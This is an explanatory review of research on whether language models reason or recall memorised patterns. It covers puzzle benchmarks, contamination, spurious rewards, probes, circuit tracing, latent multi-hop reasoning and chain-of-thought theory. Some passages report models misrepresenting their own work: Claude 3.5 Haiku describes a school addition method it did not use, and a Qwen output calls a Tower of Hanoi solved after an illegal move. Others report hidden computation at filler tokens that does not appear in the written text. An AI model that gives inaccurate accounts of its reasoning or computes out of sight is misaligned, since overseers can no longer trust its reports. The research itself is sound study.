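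*MATH-Perturb* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) made small changes to 279 hard competition problems so that the original method no longer worked. Accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and by 12.9 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Some of that drop must come from the new problems being harder, but the models also sometimes still used the original method, which difficulty alone doesn't explain.

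### Which documents shape an answer

Another approach is to trace answers back to the training data. An influence function estimates how much a model's probability of giving an answer would change if a document were missing from its training. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) used influence functions to study two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line.

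For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, it appeared about 7% of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger. A document that influenced one slope problem tended to influence others with different numbers, and many of the influential documents contained code or formulas for the procedure.

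This is good evidence that the models had learned methods rather than individual answers. But the documents were a small sample of the training data, and influence functions are approximations. Finding a slope also takes only one short formula, so the models could have learned a template for slope problems and filled in the numbers.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee and colleagues, who work at Apple, wanted problems that they could make harder in small steps and check by program. They chose four puzzles:

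- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, this takes $2^n-1$ moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap red and blue pieces at opposite ends of a row, by sliding and jumping. With $n$ pieces of each colour, this takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves.
- **River Crossing:** get pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
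- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models on puzzles of increasing size, with 25 attempts at each size. Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the fall began at seven or eight disks. Close to that point, the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their token limits. Giving them the solution method made no meaningful difference.

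The comparison between puzzles bears most directly on memorisation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing examples are scarce on the web. That would explain the difference, but outsiders can't check what was in the training data.

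### Objections about the puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to Apple's study drafted largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Apple had counted those cases as failures. Its revised version drops them and replies that the models had mostly failed on solvable cases too, starting at three pairs.

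Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable cases only. The model succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but was least reliable with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because with four seats one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, repeating the same steps. The smaller puzzles require a real search.

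Lawsen's other main objection was about output length. At roughly ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit has room for 12 or 13 disks, and some models stopped early with a remark about not making the answer too long. In a small number of trials, four models nearly always succeeded when asked instead for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks. However, that program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it is weak evidence of reasoning. Lawsen also concedes that most models failed before nine disks, well inside the limit.

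Apple's reply on this point is convincing. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, so the models were making mistakes, not just reaching the limit on output length. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at about eight disks. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives a seven-disk example from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Its moves are correct up to move 22, but move 23 breaks the rules, and the output presents the puzzle as solved at move 63. Solving the puzzle takes 127 moves with seven disks and 63 with six.

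### Why accuracy can collapse without a failure to reason

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small error rate per move is enough to make accuracy fall steeply. The figures below hold if every move has the same chance of being right and no mistake gets corrected.

| Disks | Moves | Solved at 99% per move | Solved at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
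| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) report similar collapses on nine puzzles for a group of models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They argue that accuracy would decline gradually if the models were really reasoning algorithmically, and that an abrupt fall points to pattern matching. But their formula for success on the Tower of Hanoi is the success rate per move raised to the power of the number of moves. This predicts a sharp fall even for a model that follows the right algorithm with rare mistakes, so an abrupt fall isn't enough to distinguish pattern matching from algorithmic reasoning.

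Other experiments separate carrying out a plan from finding one. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them look up one word after another and keep a running total, which required no planning. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 in a single response. If it succeeds half the time at that length and its errors are independent, it makes about one mistake in 3,000 steps.

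Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 a Tower of Hanoi with the disks labelled in random order, so that memorised move lists were useless, and put an explicit algorithm in the prompt. Accuracy still fell sharply as the number of moves grew. The fall closely matched a two-parameter formula in which small errors in how the network attends to earlier text build up until the model produces a wrong token. The experiment rules out memorised solutions as the explanation for the successes with fewer moves, but the close fit doesn't prove that accumulated attention errors cause the failures.

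One of their results supports the critics. When Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers, its accuracy varied erratically with their length and did not fit the formula until the prompt prescribed a single method. Raju and Netrapalli think the model had been using different methods for different lengths, which someone who understands addition would be unlikely to do.

If the errors are mostly random slips, repetition should remove them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe a system that completed a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, over a million moves, without a mistake. It asks for one move per model call and repeats the call until one answer leads by $k$ votes. If each call is right 99% of the time and there is only one rival answer, a lead of four gives about a 99% chance of a perfect run. People had supplied the plan and divided up the task,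 so the result shows only that a system built around a model can execute a long plan accurately.

Voting fails on Checker Jumping because a model keeps making the same mistakes. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got most moves right nearly every time but were wrong more than half the time at a few positions, which differed between models. GPT-5.2, which had the solution strategy in its prompt, completed the puzzle with 17 pieces of each colour (323 moves) in 80% of runs when it could work out eight moves ahead before committing to one. The models in Apple's study had failed at about four pieces of each colour, with or without the strategy in their prompts.

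Apple's study found a real weakness, but its Tower of Hanoi results mostly reflect how accurately models carry out long procedures. The failures on short River Crossing puzzles are better evidence that models, at least those of early 2025, had trouble planning.

### Random rewards that raise scores

Contamination can also mislead researchers about what training does. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the reward for a correct answer with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. These are the gains on MATH-500:

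| What the model was rewarded for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: rewards assigned at random | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. The same rewards did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models.

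Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must draw on something the model already had. Shao and colleagues pointed to Qwen's tendency to write Python code in its reasoning without running it. Answers containing code were more often correct, and their share rose from 65% to over 90% during training, even with spurious rewards. They traced this rise to GRPO's limit on how much each update can change a token's probability. If the probability can rise by at most a fifth, a token that starts at 0.01 can only reach 0.012, but one that starts at 0.9 can reach 1. Averaged over random rewards, this limit favours whatever the model already tends to do.

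*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributed much of the gain to memorisation. Given the first 60% of the text of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen never did so on problems released after the model. On a test of randomly generated calculations, built to rule out memorised answers, only correct rewards improved the model consistently.

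*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same signs of contamination in the newer Qwen3-8B and none in Llama or OLMo. After training with spurious rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gained slightly on LiveMathBench, a fresher test set, which the paper attributes to better-structured solutions. Memorisation and better-structured solutions therefore both seem to contribute, with memorisation accounting for most of the gain on old tests.

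Many of the studies in the dispute over base models rely on Qwen and MATH-500. Karan and Du's power sampling had its largest informative gain with Qwen on MATH-500, and a method that favours probable responses will also favour memorised ones. Contamination can distort pass@k as well. If a base model recalls an answer once in several hundred attempts, it will appear to match the reasoning model at large $k$ without having solved anything. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves with Llama 3.1, so their result doesn't depend on Qwen, but it would be more convincing if it were repeated on newer problems.

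A study that uses only Qwen on old benchmarks can therefore show how Qwen's scores changed, but little about reinforcement learning in general. Researchers can address this fairly easily by adding a second family of models, problems published after the training data ended, and a control run with random rewards. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, subtracting the gain from random rewards leaves 7.7 of the 29.1 points attributable to rewarding correct answers.

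### When the test itself is broken

Leaked problems can ruin even a well-made benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects. A model edits the code, and the project's tests decide whether it succeeded. Since the projects are public, so are the accepted fixes. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so nobody can tell from a score alone how much ability it reflects.

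Faulty tests can also make models seem unable to reason. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine the apparent mistakes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, 148 of 152 supposed errors came from faults in the question, the reference solution or the grading program. One grader gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt6)$ because the reference solution was written as $\sqrt6P/18$, which is equal. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, the model's score rose from 32.3% to 87.5% after corrections.

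Some of these corrected scores may be too high, because on most of the benchmarks the physicists checked only questions the model had failed, then removed the flawed ones. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, the score rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of 116. The number of correct answers fell from about 96 to about 91, so the whole rise came from removing questions. The CritPt result is less affected, because the physicists repaired questions where they could and kept 54 of the 56 they examined. But they lacked the official solutions and had to derive their own.

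### Unpublished research problems

The best way to rule out memorised answers is to use problems whose answers nobody has published. In February 2025, Chung, Gao and colleagues reported in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that models did not solve most of their new research-level problems. In October 2026, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems for *TheoPhysEval* from specialists across theoretical physics. Each problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 of the 50 final answers right. Without web search, it and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each got 46.

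Many of these problems are altered versions of published ones, like those in *GSM-Symbolic*, but at research level instead of school level. One takes a paper's calculation about black holes in five dimensions and asks for the result in four. The solver has to change the equations, solve them numerically and handle points where they break down. The answer is a number that can't be guessed, and the paper contains only the five-dimensional result.

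Memory still played a large part. Without web access, the models solved several problems that require detailed formulas not given in the prompts, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Human experts also recall or look up formulas, so the important question is whether the model then adapts them correctly. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which is the kind of mistake that changed-rule tests are designed to catch. On another problem, even Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a published paper, although the prompt specified different data.

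Some official answers may have leaked to the models, because some of the specialists had used AI tools when preparing their solutions. But in several cases GPT-6 Astra's answer differed from the official one, and the specialists then found errors in their own work. A model that had only memorised the official answers would have repeated those errors. Each model had only one run.

*PHYRD* (2026) makes the same contrast, with 63 problems that ask for the derivation of a published result and 43 that change the conditions of a published result. A model that relied on memorised derivations should do much better on the first group.

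### How much of the pattern-matching view survives

Leading models now solve problems whose answers were not available to copy and whose methods need real adaptation. AI systems have also produced proofs for open mathematical problems. The simple view that models only repeat stored answers or fill in fixed templates therefore no longer fits the evidence.

A narrower claim has held up better. Models are more reliable when the task, the method and the wording of the answer are common in their training data, and when they make mistakes, they often answer as if the problem were the familiar one. This was true of GPT-4 in base 9 and of Gemini 3.8 Flash in four dimensions. The strongest models now do it much less often, but users should be most careful with problems that closely resemble a well-known one but differ in one important detail.

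Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" is the hardest version to test if it includes adapting a known method. Chandra and colleagues describe their own problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. Skilled retrieval of methods could explain success on these problems, but it could also explain much of what professional physicists do.

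## Looking for reasoning inside the network

When a model solves an altered physics problem, its answer would look the same whether it adapted a remembered method or reasoned in some more general way. Researchers can learn more by examining the network while it runs. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Anything the network computes about a problem has to pass through these activations, but nobody designed them to be readable.

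Many of the best-known experiments of this kind used post-trained models. Only results from base models, or from small networks trained purely on prediction, are direct evidence about what a model can learn from prediction alone.

### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's activations. In the apple problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. To find out whether a model represents the number left after lunch, a researcher could take these steps:

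1. Write thousands of similar problems with different numbers.
2. Run the model on each and save the activations $x$ from one layer at the word "lunch".
3. Label each saved list with the right number, which is 3 for the original problem.
4. Train the probe to predict the label from $x$ on 80% of the examples, without changing the model.
5. Measure its accuracy on the other 20%.

The simplest kind is a linear probe, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$. It computes a weighted sum of the activations, $x$, for each possible label and turns the sums into probabilities. Training adjusts only the weights, $W$.

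A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may not have computed it. If the activations contain 23 and 20 separately, a flexible enough probe can learn to subtract them itself. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and run the same probe on a network with random parameters for comparison.

Even if the network did compute the 3, later layers may not use it, for example because the model has memorised the answer to this famous problem.

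### Changing the activations

To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers change it and see whether the answer changes to match. In patching, they run the model on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. In steering, they add a vector $v$ to the activations $h$ at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha v$$

A steering vector is often the average difference between a model's activations on inputs that produce some behaviour and on inputs that do not. Researchers use steering to try to make a base model work like a reasoning model.

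A good patching experiment has to rule out that the patch simply copies the other run's answer. Suppose the second problem starts with 33 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 1 more, which leaves 13 after lunch and 14 at the end. If the patch replaces only the number left after lunch, the model should answer the original problem with 13 + 6 = 19, which is not the answer to either problem. If it outputs 14, the patch has probably copied the final answer.

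An edit that has no effect proves little, because the network may store the same information elsewhere. A very strong edit can also push the activations into a state that no real input would produce.

### Board positions in a model that saw only moves

Othello is a board game in which each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network only to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves such as "F4". Its training data included neither the board nor the rules. One version learned from about 112,000 championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves.

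The network trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained one. Memorising games can't explain this. When Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on games outside the training set was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the share of squares each probe got wrong at its best layer.

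| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe hardly does better than the linear one on the random network, so it isn't computing the board state by itself. In the trained networks, it must be using something those networks have learned.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed one square on the represented board, for instance from white to black. They adjusted the activations $x$ in small steps until the probe read the new board $B'$:

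$$x'\leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L(p_\theta(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $\mathcal L$ measures how far the board decoded by the probe, $p_\theta(x)$, is from the edited board $B'$. The researchers repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also use information from earlier moves that still matches the old board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, so its representation of the board affects its predictions.

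Linear probes had failed, so Li and colleagues concluded that the representation had no simple linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found one in the same network by changing the labels. The network mainly represents which discs belong to the player about to move. The players alternate, so the same pattern of activations means black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe for "black" therefore fails, while one for "mine" works well. Adding a vector to the activations is then enough to change the network's representation of the board. So a failed probe may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong labels. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the experiments to several other language models, some already trained on ordinary text.

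Prediction alone can therefore teach a network to track something it never sees directly. This supports part of Sutskever's argument about the detective novel, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Every legal move depends on the board, and the network was trained on 20 million games and nothing else. A network can predict most sentences on the web fairly well without tracking a hidden situation so precisely.

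### Planning a solution before writing it

Ye and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to ordinary reasoning in Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, a series of controlled experiments on small networks. They used a program to generate school-style word problems and trained a GPT-2-style network on them from scratch, using only next-token prediction. There were far too many possible solutions for the network to memorise, and it also solved problems that needed more steps than any in its training data.

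In a simplified problem of this kind, the art room has 4 desks and twice as many lamps. The music room has 3 more desks than the art room has lamps, and 5 times as many chairs as the art room has lamps. How many desks does the music room have? The art room has 8 lamps, so the music room has 11 desks. The number of chairs isn't needed.

The network almost always calculated only the quantities it needed, rather than calculating everything until it found the answer, so it had to identify them before it got to them in its solution. Probes showed that it had usually identified all of them before writing the first step. Probes could also detect which quantities depended on which others, even before the question appeared and even for quantities the answer didn't require.

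Ye and colleagues used probes and did not edit the plan, but the network's mistakes suggest that it used the plan. When the network calculated an unnecessary quantity, the probes had often wrongly marked that quantity as necessary before the solution began.

This is strong evidence that a model can learn to plan by predicting text, at least when the text consists of correct solutions with no wasted steps. Ordinary web text contains many mistakes and wasted steps, so a base model trained on it may not learn to plan nearly as well.

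### From Dallas to Austin

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for intermediate steps in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Or it might have learned that "Austin" often appears near "Dallas" and "capital".

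Their method, circuit tracing, has several stages.

1. They trained a more readable replacement for part of the network. It uses 30 million features, each of which is active on only some inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable idea, such as Texas.
2. They ran the prompt and drew a graph of which features increased or reduced the activity of which others. "Error nodes" in the graph stand for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce.
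3. They removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand. The groups included "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".
4. They tested the graph by changing the activity of these groups in the original model.

In the graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", while "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin". Besides this two-step route, the graph has a direct one from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

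The edits mostly had the expected effects. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active but "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

Lindsey and colleagues then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, which activated a group of California features. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but some required a stronger intervention.

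The answer to the Oakland prompt is also Sacramento, so this swap alone cannot rule out that some transferred features directly meant "say Sacramento". Features taken from a prompt about California's state bird would have been a stricter test. But Lindsey and colleagues had labelled the features before making the edits, and suppressing each group had a different effect, so a real intermediate step is the best explanation.

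They also found signs of planning. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed a line of verse ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When they activated features for a different final word at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The experiment also used Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had already been post-trained, so it cannot show when the model's knowledge of state capitals and the steps that combine it formed, though both probably came from pretraining.

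### Addition by rules of thumb

The same method showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by running two calculations in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised table for the last digits, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. When asked how it got this answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. A model's explanation of its work may therefore not match the computation that produced the answer.

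The two parts, which a critic could call shortcuts, combine into a method that works as long as the estimate is close enough. The model uses this method well beyond textbook sums. The features for adding 6 and 9 were also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced them with features for adding 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998.

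The model can also use one result to compute another. For (4 + 5) × 3, its features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards saying "9", but they also activated features that led to 27. This meets a modest standard of reasoning, in which a system reliably combines intermediate results, but it meets Mitchell's stricter standard only if the method also handles much longer numbers and other number bases.

### When both facts are known but the answer fails

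A correct answer to a two-step question may come from a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can guess "the United States" because she is American. Yang and colleagues therefore left out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training data.

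Even so, among questions for which they could recall both facts, the best models answered about 80% when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. The strongest models at the time were all post-trained.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, went further by inventing the facts, so that no shortcut could exist. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, both already post-trained, on statements about fictional people and things. The models could combine two invented facts if they wrote out the steps, but not if they had to answer immediately. When one fact was invented and the other was common knowledge, they sometimes succeeded without writing out the steps.

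The order of the layers may explain the difference. Without written steps, the network has to find the first fact in an early layer and use it to look up the second in a later one. If it can look up the second fact only in early layers, it finds the first fact too late to use it. Facts that occur in many contexts during pretraining may be available at more depths than facts from a short round of training. A chain of thought avoids this problem because the written intermediate answer goes back in at the first layer.

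### How much models can do without writing steps

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested newer models under this restriction on fairly easy competition mathematics. His *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right when it had to answer immediately. Its score rose to 51% when irrelevant text such as "1 2 3" was placed between the question and the answer. Models released before 2024 had not benefited from such filler.

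In January 2026 Greenblatt turned to chains of facts, with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The questions were designed so that guessing common answers would score below 5%. These are the results with whichever set-up suited each model best:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
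| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance with four steps. All three models in the table are post-trained, so the results don't show how well a base model would do. Users can't turn off Gemini's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected.

Recalling facts one after another seems to be much harder than combining them. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 was perfect on two and three steps and scored over 75% on four. Recalling facts in parallel is also easier than recalling them in sequence. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right in all 128 attempts when asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). A harder question was to name the element whose atomic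 number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (lead, 76 + 6 = 82). Gemini got it right 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did.

The filler text is the same whatever the question, so only the activations at those positions can carry an intermediate result. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) confirms that they can in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models with public weights, probably in their post-trained versions. A transformer stores some results of its computation at each token, and these are used in processing later tokens. When the experimenters moved the stored results at the filler positions from one problem to another, the model's answers switched accordingly. A model can therefore do useful computation at filler tokens that doesn't appear in the text.

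Models' ability to reason without written steps is growing more slowly than their ability to reason with them. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks to estimate the length of tasks that models can complete without a chain of thought at a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length has doubled roughly once a year. An earlier study found a doubling every 182 days on software tasks in which models could write out their reasoning. Redwood Research attributes most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning. The benchmarks include some factual recall, so the estimate doesn't measure reasoning alone.

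### Symbols inside the activations

Many researchers once thought that reasoning required symbols arranged in a definite structure, as in logic or algebra. A network has only lists of numbers, and adding the lists for separate words loses their order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" give the same result. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) summarises an October item in Yale's newsletter about the linguist Tom McCoy, who also led the cipher study of GPT-4. McCoy compared symbolic structure in the models to a pointillist painting, in which patterns emerge only from a distance. The study is very probably *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), published that August.

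They tested whether networks record each item together with its position. Their formula extends one that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, one of the co-authors, proposed in 1990:

$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

Each $f_i$ is a vector for an item, such as "cats", and each $r_i$ is a vector for its role, such as "subject". The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a table. Smolensky's original version is the sum of these tables. The added $W$ and $b$ turn that sum into a vector of the size the network uses.

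For example, let "cats" be (2, 1) and "dogs" (0, 3), with (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

whereas simply adding the two words gives (2, 4) both times.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, a post-trained reasoning model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They then replaced the model's activations for the input with the formula's output. The model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

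The formula also allows precise edits. For −2 + 3 × −4, subtracting the term for "3 in this position" and adding the one for "8 in this position" should change the answer from −14 to −34. This type of edit worked 98% of the time. Another edit moved "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and the model responded as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

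McCoy and colleagues also left some combinations out when fitting the formula, such as a particular word as the subject. The formula still predicted the activations for those combinations better than a demanding chance baseline on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. So the model generally has a systematic way of combining items with roles, rather than a separate code for each pair.

This answers an old objection that networks cannot represent structure at all. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because most of the edits changed the problem the model was solving rather than a step in its solution. The experimenters had to propose the roles themselves, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim to explain how the network builds these representations. They think networks only approximate symbol systems, which would fit the failed edits.

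The evidence about base models is weaker. McCoy and colleagues also studied GPT-2 XL and Pythia-12b, both trained only on prediction, and found that the activations at a full stop record the words of the preceding sentence and their order in the same structured way. But for these models, they tested the formula by feeding its output to a separate network they had trained to reconstruct the sentence. Their experiments therefore show that training on prediction alone can produce structured representations, but only the GPT-OSS experiments show a model using them to answer questions.

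## Testing whether the written steps produce the answer

A chain of thought is much easier to read than activations, but it may not show how the model reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added two numbers by one method and described another. Similarly, a model that writes 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 may have computed 9 before writing anything. Researchers test for this by changing the written steps and checking whether the answer changes. Theory also suggests that the text matters for some problems and not for others.

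### What writing adds to an unchanged network

Almost all language models are transformers, networks that pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does many calculations at once, but it needs the output of the layer below it. A model with 80 layers can therefore build one result on another in about 80 stages before it produces a token. When the model writes down an intermediate result, that result is fed back into the first layer, and the next token gets another 80 stages.

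Tracking a series of swaps shows why this matters. Five cups stand in a row, A B C D E. Swapping the first and third gives C B A D E. Swapping the second and third then gives C A B D E, and swapping the first and fifth gives E A B D C. The order of the swaps affects the result, so counting how often each pair changes places isn't enough. Someone who writes down the row after every swap needs only the last row and the next swap to work out the new row, however long the series is.

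A faster method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds this way and a million take 20. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the series, while the number of layers stays the same. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses this problem as its test case because, with five or more objects, it is as hard as any problem of its kind. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that following the moves in a chess game is equally hard.

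TC⁰ is the class of problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of rounds, where a step may take a majority vote over many inputs. In NC¹, the number of rounds may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The five-cup problem is in NC¹, and most complexity theorists believe it is outside TC⁰. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved two results about arithmetic in which numbers start again at 0 on reaching a prime such as 7. If the theorists are right, a transformer with any fixed number of layers can't directly evaluate some long expressions unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in their length. But a transformer with five layers, and a width that doesn't depend on the length, can write out a correct solution in steps. With 7 as the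 prime, it would turn (5 + 4) × 3 into 2 × 3 and then into 6. They also proved both results for systems of linear equations, where four layers are enough.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the length of the chain matters. If $t$ is the number of written steps and $n$ the length of the input, their main result is

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t)\subseteq\mathrm{CoT}(t)\subseteq\widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t^2+n^2)$$

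The left side means that some transformer can write roughly $t$ tokens to do whatever a simple computer does in $t$ steps. The right side means that a computer could reproduce the transformer's work in roughly $t^2+n^2$ steps, so the chain adds a lot of power but not unlimited power.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, so probably not a long series of swaps |
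| In proportion to $\log n$ | Slightly more at best; Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where this helps |
| In proportion to $n$ | Any process with a fixed number of states, such as the 120 possible orders of five cups |
| A polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proofs use a slightly idealised transformer, but experimental results are consistent with them. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on rearrangements like the cup swaps and on two other tasks that seem to require sequential steps. Shallow networks succeeded when they wrote out the steps, but networks that didn't had to be very deep or failed altogether.

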